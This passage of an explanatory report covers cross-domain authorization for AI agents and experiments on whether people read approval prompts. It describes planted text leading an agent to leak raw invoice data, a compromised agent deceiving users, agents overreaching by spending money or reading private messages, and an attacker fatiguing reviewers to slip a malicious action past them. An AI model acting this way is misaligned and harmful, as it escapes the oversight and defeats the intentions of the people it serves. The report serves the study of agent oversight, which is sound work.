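The grant has to identify Ana exactly as an ordinary login to B would. If she has never logged in there, B may create an account for her when it receives the grant. The provider also has to know P's client identifier at B, which can differ from the one P uses at firm A, so somebody has to keep a record of which identifiers match.

Ana never sees a consent screen at B because an administrator at firm A has made the decision for her. This removes one source of repeated requests, but she also loses a chance to learn where P is going. B's server can still narrow or refuse the access. This division of authority makes sense for firm A's travel budget but would not for Ana's private card, and only B's own policy prevents firm A's provider from granting too much.

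Parecki and colleagues restrict the method to clients that can store a secret securely. Other clients should send the user through the usual consent screen. They also forbid reusing a grant at a second authorization server further down the chain. Each further server needs a new grant from an identity provider it trusts for logins, and bank C does not trust firm A for logins.

The draft also doesn't specify how to record a chain of agents. P may send an actor token with its request, but Parecki and colleagues leave the processing of that token to future extensions, including whether the grant should contain an `act` claim. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one such extension, a short-lived token that carries evidence of the delegation chain so far and lets a server issue the next grant without making Ana log in again. Its main use case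 is a set of services that share one identity provider, and the bank is not among them.

The draft is a working group document from May 2026 and expires on 22 November unless renewed, but companies are already using it. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), relies on it, and the MCP maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026, according to Descope, an identity vendor. The maintainers had heard that authorization and repeated consent prompts were among the biggest difficulties for enterprises, according to the MCP blog. Okta is the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic has added it to its Claude products and Microsoft to Visual Studio Code, and services such as Asana, Figma and Linear accept it.

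Atlassian, whose version is in private beta, confirms that its server still issues its own limited tokens after checking the grant. Okta reports more than 25 new integrations. Because these are vendors' announcements about their own products, they are good evidence that the exchange works between different companies' software but show little about how well administrators set the policies.

### From pairwise agreements to a common anchor

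Both methods require an arrangement between each pair of domains that deal with each other. If n organisations all deal with one another, they need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, one for each pair. If they all accept one common anchor instead, each needs an agreement only with the anchor.

| Organisations | Pairwise agreements | Agreements with one anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

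An anchor doesn't reduce the number of agreements needed for Ana's trip, which involves only three organisations, but it lets the thousandth member of a large network negotiate one agreement instead of 999. A single anchor for the whole world is unlikely, but k anchors that recognise one another need only k(k − 1)/2 agreements among themselves. A thousand organisations under ten such anchors would need 1,045 agreements, one for each organisation and 45 between the anchors.

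OpenID Federation, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, implements such anchors with a chain of signed statements. Suppose a travel industry body T is the anchor, an employers' association N has joined T, and N has admitted firm A. Company B has only T's public key.

1. B fetches firm A's statement about itself, which contains firm A's keys and names N as its superior.
2. B fetches N's statement about firm A, which confirms those keys.
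3. B fetches N's statement about itself, which names T, and T's statement about N, which confirms N's keys.
4. B checks T's signature with the key it already has, then N's signature with the key that T confirmed, then firm A's with the key that N confirmed.

T and N can add rules to their statements, such as a list of permitted signature methods, and a body lower in the chain cannot relax a rule set above it. T and N can also issue trust marks, which are signed confirmations that a member has met some requirement, such as passing an audit. To expel firm A, N stops issuing statements about it, and the old ones expire.

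The chain gives B a reason to accept firm A's keys. It identifies organisations and their servers, but not Ana, and it establishes what permissions mean only if T's membership rules define a common vocabulary. Good rules can do this and also cover liability. In card networks, a shop and a bank that have never dealt with each other have long relied on shared rules of this kind. Relying on T also concentrates risk, because anyone who steals its signing key can introduce a false firm A to every member at once. In a pairwise arrangement, a key stolen from one organisation endangers only its partners.

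### Identities for programs, and credentials that travel

Inside firm A, somebody has to make sure that the program calling itself P really is P. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, handles this without passwords. When P starts, a local service inspects it, for example by checking which machine and which software package it runs from, and then issues a certificate or token that expires soon. The identifier looks like a web address:

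`spiffe://firm-a.example/agents/p`

To accept such identities, firm B imports firm A's public keys, which is another pairwise agreement. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, builds on the same idea for programs that call each other across clouds and services. Its designs include a proof that the caller holds a private key.

This also helps with agents that run as many copies. A server that has to decide whether `agent-q-47` belongs to Q can rely on company B's SPIFFE service, which has a record of what it started. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature standards for authenticating agents, but they point out that such an identity establishes only that a trusted process is running, not what the process will do next.

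Verifiable credentials work more like paper certificates. An issuer signs a set of statements about somebody, the holder keeps the file, and a verifier checks the signature without contacting the issuer. Firm A could give Ana a credential confirming that she is an employee with a travel budget of 1,500 euros. P could then present the credential, with proof that Ana allowed P to do so, to a hotel with no connection to firm A's systems.

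The hotel still needs firm A's public key and a reason to believe that firm A may issue such statements, because anyone could pose as an employer and issue a correctly signed credential for an employee who doesn't exist. Another obstacle is that three families of credential formats compete. DeCock reports that the OpenID Foundation and the standards body ISO set up a joint working group this summer to make it easier to handle all three. Otsuka and colleagues found incompatible credential formats, roots of trust and delegation rules among commercial products for agents.

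### First contact with an unknown service

Suppose P finds a small airline that has no contract with firm A and belongs to no federation. The airline's server needs some way to recognise P, and P needs some way to judge the airline. Four mechanisms reduce the amount of preparation:

| Mechanism | What it authenticates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open client registration | At most, that the same client has come back | Who runs the client |
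| Client metadata document | That a web address vouches for the client's details | Whether the owner of the address is honest |
| Registry | Whatever the registry checked on admission | What has changed since |
| Web Bot Auth | That a request came from the holder of an operator's key | For whom the agent acts, and what that person allowed |

With open registration, which South criticised in MCP, P sends the airline's server a name and a return address and receives a client identifier.

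A client metadata document replaces this step. P's developer publishes a short file at a web address, containing P's name, its permitted return addresses and perhaps a public key. P uses that address as its client identifier, and the airline's server fetches the file when P first appears. Parecki and colleagues note that such addresses form a shared namespace, so an identity provider no longer has to record which identifier each client has at each service. But the file is public, so if P runs on Ana's laptop and has no secret key, another program on the laptop could claim the same address.

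A registry is a directory of agents or tools. An entry is only as trustworthy as the checks the operator makes before listing it. If the operator checks only that the publisher controls a certain domain, a listing gives little more assurance than a metadata document. If reviewers have examined the software, their findings apply only to the version they examined. Firm A can also run its own registry and allow P to contact only the services on it. This improves safety but prevents P from contacting most services it hasn't dealt with before.

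Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, suits agents that visit ordinary websites. The agent signs parts of each web request with its operator's private key, and the site fetches the matching public key from a directory on the operator's domain. Until now, many sites have recognised bots by a name in the request, which any program can copy, or by their network address. By checking the signature, the airline can admit one operator's agents and block impostors. The signature contains no information about Ana, so the airline cannot tell from it whether she approved the booking.

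P has the same problem in the other direction. The airline's web certificate proves that the server belongs to a certain domain, but a fraudster can get a certificate for a domain that differs from the airline's by one letter.

Even a perfectly verified identity is weak evidence of good conduct. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a language model can respond differently to the same input, and that its behaviour can change if it is reconfigured between registration and action. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, list three ways an agent can produce a valid signature without valid authority: it acts outside its delegated purpose, its sponsor's authority has changed in the meantime, or the transaction differs from the one a human approved. They add that humans have the same problem, since a finance director can sign under a delegation that the company has since amended.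 Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells a remedy, but the cases are plausible.

An identity does let the airline punish the operator afterwards, by blocking it, complaining or suing. Blocking deters a fraudster only if the gain from one fraud is smaller than the cost of a new identity plus the future business lost with the old one. An established travel company would lose a lot of future business, but someone with a new 10-euro domain gains far more from a stolen 900-euro ticket than they lose with the domain.

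### How a withdrawal crosses the border

If Ana cancels the trip, or firm A discovers that an attacker controls P, firm A can immediately stop its own server from issuing new grants. But the access tokens that B's server has already issued keep working.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues limit this exposure by advising B not to issue refresh tokens, which a client can use to get new access tokens without going back to firm A. Without one, P needs a valid grant from firm A to replace an expired access token. If a grant lasts for time g and an access token for time T, P can redeem the grant just before it expires, so access can outlast the withdrawal by up to g + T. The example messages in the chaining specification use 60 seconds for each, which gives two minutes. Parecki and colleagues' examples contain a grant that lasts 1,000 seconds and an access token that lasts 24 hours, which gives more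 than 24 hours and 16 minutes. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the delay depends on the access token's lifetime, which B chooses.

To end access sooner, firm A has to tell B. The Shared Signals Framework, another OpenID Foundation specification, lets B subscribe to a stream of events from firm A. Firm A sends B a signed message about each event, or B collects it at the next poll. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a device that no longer meets security rules. When B learns that firm A has ended Ana's session, it can look up her tokens and cancel them.

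The main CAEP specification leaves many choices to developers, so two products that comply with it may fail to work together. A narrower profile specifies the details, such as the signature method and the operations that both sides must support. DeCock reports that the working group recommended this profile for final approval and that the Foundation's members are scheduled to vote on it from 26 September to 10 October 2026.

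The vocabulary suits employees' logins better than chains of agents. The eight events concern sessions, tokens, credentials, devices and levels of risk or assurance. None is specifically for reporting that P's delegation to Q for one conference has ended while Q's work on a holiday continues. B would also need to know which grant each of its tokens came from, and firm A would need to refer to Ana by an identifier that B recognises.

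Account de-provisioning is coarser still. When Ana leaves firm A, its personnel system can use SCIM to deactivate her account at B. This ends all her access there, provided that B also cancels the tokens it issued earlier. Some services may let those tokens work until they expire. De-provisioning suits a departure, but it removes far too much access when Ana has only cancelled a trip.

Each border between domains needs its own channel for reporting that authority has been withdrawn. If firm A's message reaches B in five seconds, and B's message reaches the bank in another five, R loses access after ten. If B subscribes to firm A's events but sends none, the bank doesn't hear of the withdrawal, and R's token works until it expires. No standard can make B take part. The bank can protect itself by issuing short-lived tokens, or by asking B before each payment whether the authority still stands,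 but if B ignores withdrawals, it may also give wrong answers. Firm A could notify the bank directly if it knew that the bank was involved, which depends on who may see the delegation chain.

### Traceability and privacy

An auditor wants the whole chain from Ana to R, but Ana may not want the bank to know which conference she attends. Firm A also has good reason to hide the names of its internal systems, because those names would help an attacker find a way in.

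The protocols for crossing between domains mostly limit disclosure. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that holds the claims "account type: premium" and "transaction limit: $10,000". A payment gateway needs only the limit, so the bank's server leaves out the account type. DeCock describes another draft that does the same for transaction tokens. A firm's authorization server reads the detailed internal token, removes what a partner doesn't need, and issues a separate grant, so the internal token never leaves the firm. Parecki and colleagues forbid services from using a particular public metadata field to list the identity providers they trust, because the list would reveal business relationships.

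Each of these omissions also deprives the auditor of information. If B's server removes Q's name before the grant reaches the bank, the bank cannot tell which payments to re-examine when Q turns out to be compromised.

Selective disclosure offers a partial way out. The issuer of a credential doesn't sign the statements directly. For each statement it picks a random value, the salt, and computes

hᵢ = H(saltᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ),

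where H is a hash function. It then signs the list of fingerprints h₁, h₂ and so on. Suppose Ana's credential covers her name, employer, travel budget and salary grade. To show a hotel only her employer and budget, she sends the signed list together with the salts and values for those two. The hotel recomputes both fingerprints and finds them in the list. The salt prevents guessing. Without it, the hotel could compute the fingerprints of all ten possible salary grades and see which one matched.

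The technique works well for hiding a salary grade but has several limits for chains of agents. The party that chooses what to reveal may have a reason to hide something, and a chain from which Q can hide an embarrassing delegate is of little use to a bank. The bank therefore has to decide which fields to require, and a powerful bank can require them all. The signed list is also the same each time Ana presents it, so a hotel and an airline that compare records can recognise her even if neither learns her name. Firm A can prevent this by issuing a separate copy for each use, but it must then issue and store many more credentials. The details of a payment, such as 880 euros to one airline at 10:42, may also identify her without any credential.

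If there is a dispute, somebody has to be able to recover the hidden information. For example, the bank could receive only a reference number for the chain, while firm A and company B keep the names and reveal them to an auditor on request. This protects Ana in ordinary cases, but in a dispute the bank depends on records held by the companies whose conduct is in question.

### Payments as an easier case

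With a payment, all parties can say quite exactly what somebody authorised: a payer, a payee, an amount, a currency and a time. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025 with a group of payment and technology companies, puts these into signed records called mandates. The original version has three kinds:

- A cart mandate covers a purchase that Ana approves on the spot. The merchant signs the exact contents and price, and Ana signs the same cart with a key on her device.
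- An intent mandate covers a purchase in her absence. Ana signs the conditions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry time, together with the agent's description of what it understood her to want.
- A payment mandate goes to the payment network and the card issuer. It indicates that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If Ana signs a cart containing an 880-euro flight, company B, the airline and the bank can all check the same record. The fields have an agreed meaning, so they don't have to translate firm A's permissions. Ana signed the cart herself, so they don't have to ask whether firm A may charge her private card. The mandates don't decide who bears a loss, but card networks and banks already have procedures for disputes. A signed cart is better evidence than a log entry with Ana's name.

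An intent mandate is weaker, because its conditions can leave out something that mattered to Ana, such as the arrival date. Her signature on the agent's description helps only if she read it. Someone also has to prevent two purchases under one mandate. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving the money before approving a payment, then issuing a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. This would stop the second purchase, but their paper describes an architecture and an illustrative scenario and reports no trial.

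DeCock describes an early IETF draft that would extend approval of an exact operation beyond payments. When an agent attempts a risky operation, such as a 5,000-dollar transfer, the service refuses and returns a signed description of the operation. The agent must pass this description unchanged to an authorization server, which finds the right person to approve it and then issues a token for that operation only. Because the service writes the description, the agent cannot ask Ana to approve one thing and then do another.

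The method relies on the structured permissions of RFC 9396, so it suits transfers better than loosely worded tasks. It also gives every service in every domain a way to interrupt Ana. The airline, the bank and Company B may each have good reason to ask for her approval, but none of them can see how many requests she has already received that day.

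## What experiments show about repeated approval requests

The airline, the bank and company B can all ask for Ana's approval, but their requests protect her only if she reads them. Long before AI agents existed, researchers tested whether people read security prompts. They often attribute poor results to habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often it happens.

### Phones, consent dialogs and browser warnings

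Android phones used to show a list of permissions before installing an app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory. Of the laboratory participants, 17 percent looked at the list and 42 percent did not know permissions existed, according to slides by co-author Egelman (2012). Repetition is therefore not the only reason for inattention, since people can't tire of a screen they have never noticed.

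Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that stressed that users had a choice made people less likely to consent. They concluded that licence agreements had probably trained users to accept any dialog that interrupts them and demands agreement. This is their interpretation, since they did not track how many such dialogs each user had seen.

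Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, the figures were 33 percent in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. The two browsers have different users, so design may not explain the whole difference, but many people do heed warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that better designs have since raised the share who do, although many people still don't understand the warnings. Most people see these warnings only occasionally, whereas an agent may need approval every few minutes.

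### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the agent's default setting so that an automated check reviews each action and the user no longer has to approve it. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), supports this change with an experiment on human approval.

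Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

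The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and subtraction gives the remaining figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

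If each command had needed approval from both the check and the testers, 943 would have been blocked. The testers would have added only about half a percentage point to the check's result. They refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Human review is most useful when people notice what the software overlooks. These testers seldom did, although six cases are too few to show reliably how often that happens.

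Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at every point, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed that command at random or gave all testers sessions of equal length. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they will be overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Suppose that half of the testers are careful and refuse 29 percent of dangerous commands, half are hurried and refuse 5 percent, and nobody tires. Early in the sessions, the average refusal rate is 17 percent. If only the hurried testers reach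 a fiftieth prompt, the late average is 5 percent. These invented groups reproduce Anthropic's figures without any fatigue. The decline would be much better evidence of fatigue if every tester had answered the same number of prompts and the vendor had placed the dangerous command at random.

Even a real decline could have several causes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an observational study of people who review code written by agents, found that approvals rose while comments fell by 28 percent. It considers three explanations: well-founded trust, a growing backlog and habit. It favours habit, because reviewers who had only become more trusting could have kept inspecting the code as closely as before, but it can't exclude the other two. Anthropic's testers also had some reason to expect another harmless prompt after seeing 50.

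Fatigue within a session would explain only a small part of the result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have been in the habit of approving requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they use the "Always Allow" button simply to get rid of prompts. Others may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic describes its participants as "professional testers" in the text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, so it isn't clear how many could judge a command.

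The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reported a low figure, with only 8.6 percent of 303 participants noticing that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

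Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, because it sells the product and was defending a new default. It doesn't publish the commands or report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. The second omission matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the check missed 11 percent of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

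### Standing rules set to "ask"

Ana could make some decisions in advance so that fewer requests reach her during the day. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who do not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The user's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 scripted actions. The other 7 were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

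Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a language model had already sorted the actions. It allowed 8 and left 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

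| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt concerned overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval did (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than automated review did, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable reduction in total time.

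Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule defers the decision to a prompt when the request arrives. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 came back as prompts, and participants approved 133.

Users' own settings affected which prompts they saw. Someone who refuses all access to private data will choose "never" and won't see the prompts she would have denied, which raises the approval rate among the rest. This can explain part of the gap in approval rates, but not why more overreach went through overall. When automatic decisions are included, 148 of the 245 actions ran, or 60 percent, compared with 40 percent under per-action approval.

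Yan's data do not show why people approved more. Participants may have assumed that an action that had passed their own rules was already fairly safe. They may also have seen the "ask" rule as the precaution and taken less care over the prompt. Nobody has tested either explanation. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so they could not have told from that feeling that the rules protected them less.

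Broad categories partly explain why participants chose so many "ask" rules. Ana can't set "never" for spending money if she wants the assistant to book her ride. But that doesn't apply to private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" while 10 chose "never". Participants did not know which actions were coming, so they had some reason to choose "ask".

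Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated decisions, for example by offering an "allow" rule for a recipient if the user always approves messages to them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, indicates that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep working, so it doesn't prove that the user wants the same decision in future.

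Several features of the experiment limit what the 20-point difference shows. The day was scripted, took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money at risk. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited only for the standing-rules group, so assignment was no longer fully random. Among participants from before that change, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. Real rules would also depend on software to sort actions into categories, which Yan did by hand for the experiment. When a language model did the sorting in a separate test, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered.

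The comparison between 18 prompts and 10 does not support the idea that fewer prompts lead to more careful decisions. People in the automated-review group saw the same seven overreaching requests among fewer harmless ones, yet approved slightly more of the seven. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants who knew that software had already cleared some actions may also have relied on it too much.

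### Why people refused 60 percent in one study and 14 in the other

Yan's participants stopped about 60 percent of the overreach when they had to approve every action, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap in results.

| | Yan, per-action approval | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
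| Requests to refuse | 7 of 18 | 1 per session |
| What participants were there to do | Supervise the assistant | Take part in a coding study |
| Participants | People outside the software industry | Paid testers |
| What the prompt showed | A description, such as "Read your private messages" | A command |
| Reason to refuse | The user had not asked for it | It was dangerous |

The number of prompts explains very little of the 46-percentage-point gap in refusal rates between the studies. Among testers who saw the command early, the refusal rate was about 17 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for all testers. That accounts for about 3 points of the gap.

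The share of bad requests seems a more likely cause. In Yan's study, more than a third of requests were bad, so participants soon met one and had reason to look for others. One of Anthropic's testers might see 50 harmless prompts before a bad one. This explanation is untested because neither experiment varied the share of bad requests.

The participants' task may matter as much, though this is also untested. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions as the assistant worked. For someone doing a coding task, a permission prompt interrupts the work, and approving it is the quickest way to continue. Differences between the participants could affect the results in either direction, because a developer knows more about commands than a layperson but has probably clicked through far more prompts.

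The wording probably contributed too. A layperson immediately understands "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes that prompts in coding tools show commands but not their effects on files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything its author put into the script. However, Anthropic describes its test commands as clearly dangerous, and neither study showed the same action both as a command and in plain language.

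The two refusal rates also measure somewhat different things. A participant who doesn't want a lounge pass will refuse it without having to notice any danger. She may also be happy for the assistant to do something she didn't ask for. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let it call the airport to confirm the flight, an action Yan counts as overreach. Without that action, the group's refusal rate rises to 68 percent. Yan's figure therefore reflects people's preferences as well as their attention, while nobody in Anthropic's study had a good reason to approve the command.

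### Approval screens that show consequences

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) varied what people saw when asked to approve requests that look harmless on their own. Suppose a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send the auditor that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives no sign of the problem. The paper calls this a cumulative authorization failure.

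They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

1. The conventional screen briefly described the action.
2. The second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
3. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps in order of time.
4. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the example, it told the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not tell her whether this broke the user's instructions.

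Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, 6 of them malicious. This gave 960 decisions in total, with 120 malicious and 120 harmless requests per screen.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
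| Full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequences | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests than people with the log, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which is compatible with no benefit. The intervals for comprehension and harmless approvals also include zero. The time saving of about 5 seconds is a little clearer, since its interval just excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

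The consequence screen did not help when a violation depended on how several steps were linked. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The effect of each screen also depends on the share of requests that are malicious. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 requests are malicious and that people still approve and refuse requests at the rates in the table. Switching from the conventional screen to the consequence screen would reduce the number of malicious requests approved from 5.5 to 2.4, but increase the number of harmless requests refused from about 83 to about 140. Real rates would probably differ, because people who almost never see a malicious request may stop looking for one. Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary the share of malicious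 requests.

Each volunteer also made only 12 decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still read the screen after 100. At the median decision times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the conventional screen and 55 minutes with the consequence screen.

Finally, the volunteers saw correct statements, but a product would have to generate them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every step and traces which files came from which data. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 of 80, but only 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. An incomplete record is likely in Ana's case, because company B and bank C keep their own records of what Q and R did. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people might trust a confidently worded but wrong statement, and have not yet tested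 whether reviewers would notice one.

### A model of limited attention

A filter could send Ana only the requests that look risky, but someone has to decide how many to send. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending more can make the system less safe, because each request uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a dangerous one later. The result comes from a computer simulation without human subjects.

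In the model, ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has seen, including the current one, and r(ℓ) is the probability that she stops the current request if it is dangerous:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

She catches every dangerous request up to number C, her capacity. Each further request lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. With C = 25, she has a 90 percent chance of catching a dangerous request if it is number 30 and a 50 percent chance if it is number 50.

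Suppose Ana's agents make 100 requests in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and her capacity is 25. The filter allows any request it doesn't send her. A strict filter sends her the 10 requests that look riskiest, 5 of which are dangerous. A more cautious filter sends her 40, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the third option is to send her all 100. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly among those she sees, her average reliability is 100 percent for 10 requests, 94 percent for 40 and 55.6 percent for 100.

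| Requests sent to Ana | Dangerous ones the filter allows | Dangerous ones Ana approves | Total that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 1 | 9 × 0.06 = 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 × 0.444 = 4.44 | 4.44 |

Sending Ana 40 requests is safest, and sending all 100 lets almost three times as many dangerous actions through. But this depends on how well the filter chooses the 40. If it picked them at random, they would include only 4 of the 10 dangerous requests on average. The filter would allow the other 6 and Ana would approve an average of 0.24 more, for a total of 6.24, so it would be safer to send her everything. Sending 40 is safer than sending all 100 only if the filter finds at least 6 of the 10 dangerous requests.

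Turan's simulation uses 125 coding actions that he himself labelled as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. A language model scored how risky each action was, and the simulated reviewer received those above a threshold. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best result came from sending 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer, which let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 57 percent through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72 percent.

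Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. He chose the numbers in the formula and did not fit them to data. Even his estimate of how much reviewers disagree about risk comes from a language model playing three roles. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but it does not show what a real reviewer's capacity is or whether their reliability falls in this way.

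In the model, Ana catches every dangerous request while she is fresh. That assumption seems far too favourable, because Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent early in a session. If Ana's reliability at every point were 17 percent of the modelled value, about 9.2 of the 10 dangerous actions would go through with 10 requests, 8.6 with 40 and 9.1 with 100. Forty requests would still be best, but the choice would hardly matter. Limiting the number of requests helps much more if people can recognise a dangerous one.

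An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. If the filter sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests. The malicious action is the 45th request, 20 above her capacity, so she has a 40 percent chance of approving it. A filter that sends only 26 percent of routine actions keeps her within her capacity until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

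Several organisations can cause the same overload without an attacker if they all send requests to the same person. If the airline, the bank and company B each send Ana 20 requests, each stays below her assumed capacity of 25, but together they send 60. In the model, her chance of stopping a dangerous action by the sixtieth request is 30 percent.

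## What use of deployed agents shows about approval prompts

Agents in daily use produce far more approval requests than experiments do, but usually nobody has checked which of those requests deserved a refusal. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers plant a bad request and count how many people refuse it. Most of the published figures on daily use concern Claude Code and come from Anthropic, which sells it.

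### Approval rates in Claude Code

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Neither publication states how many users it covers or over what period, so the increase may not mean that individual users approved prompts more often. By August, some users had also switched to automated review and no longer answered most prompts.

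Anthropic thinks that many users approve by reflex, but it concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. That alone could produce a high approval rate. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve a refusal. A perfectly attentive user refuses those 30 and has an approval rate of 97 percent. A user who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random has the same rate, but stops on average only 0.9 of the bad ones. Distinguishing these users requires knowing which requests were bad, so the 1,053 testers who faced a planted dangerous command provide better evidence about attention than the usage figures do.

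Claude Code can also write a plan before it starts work and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts. The contrast fits the idea that people stop reading when requests are small and frequent, but there are other explanations. Users usually see a plan while they are still thinking about what they want, and a plan may be wrong more often than a single command. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach and asking for another draft takes little effort. The rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

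### Users who turn the prompts off

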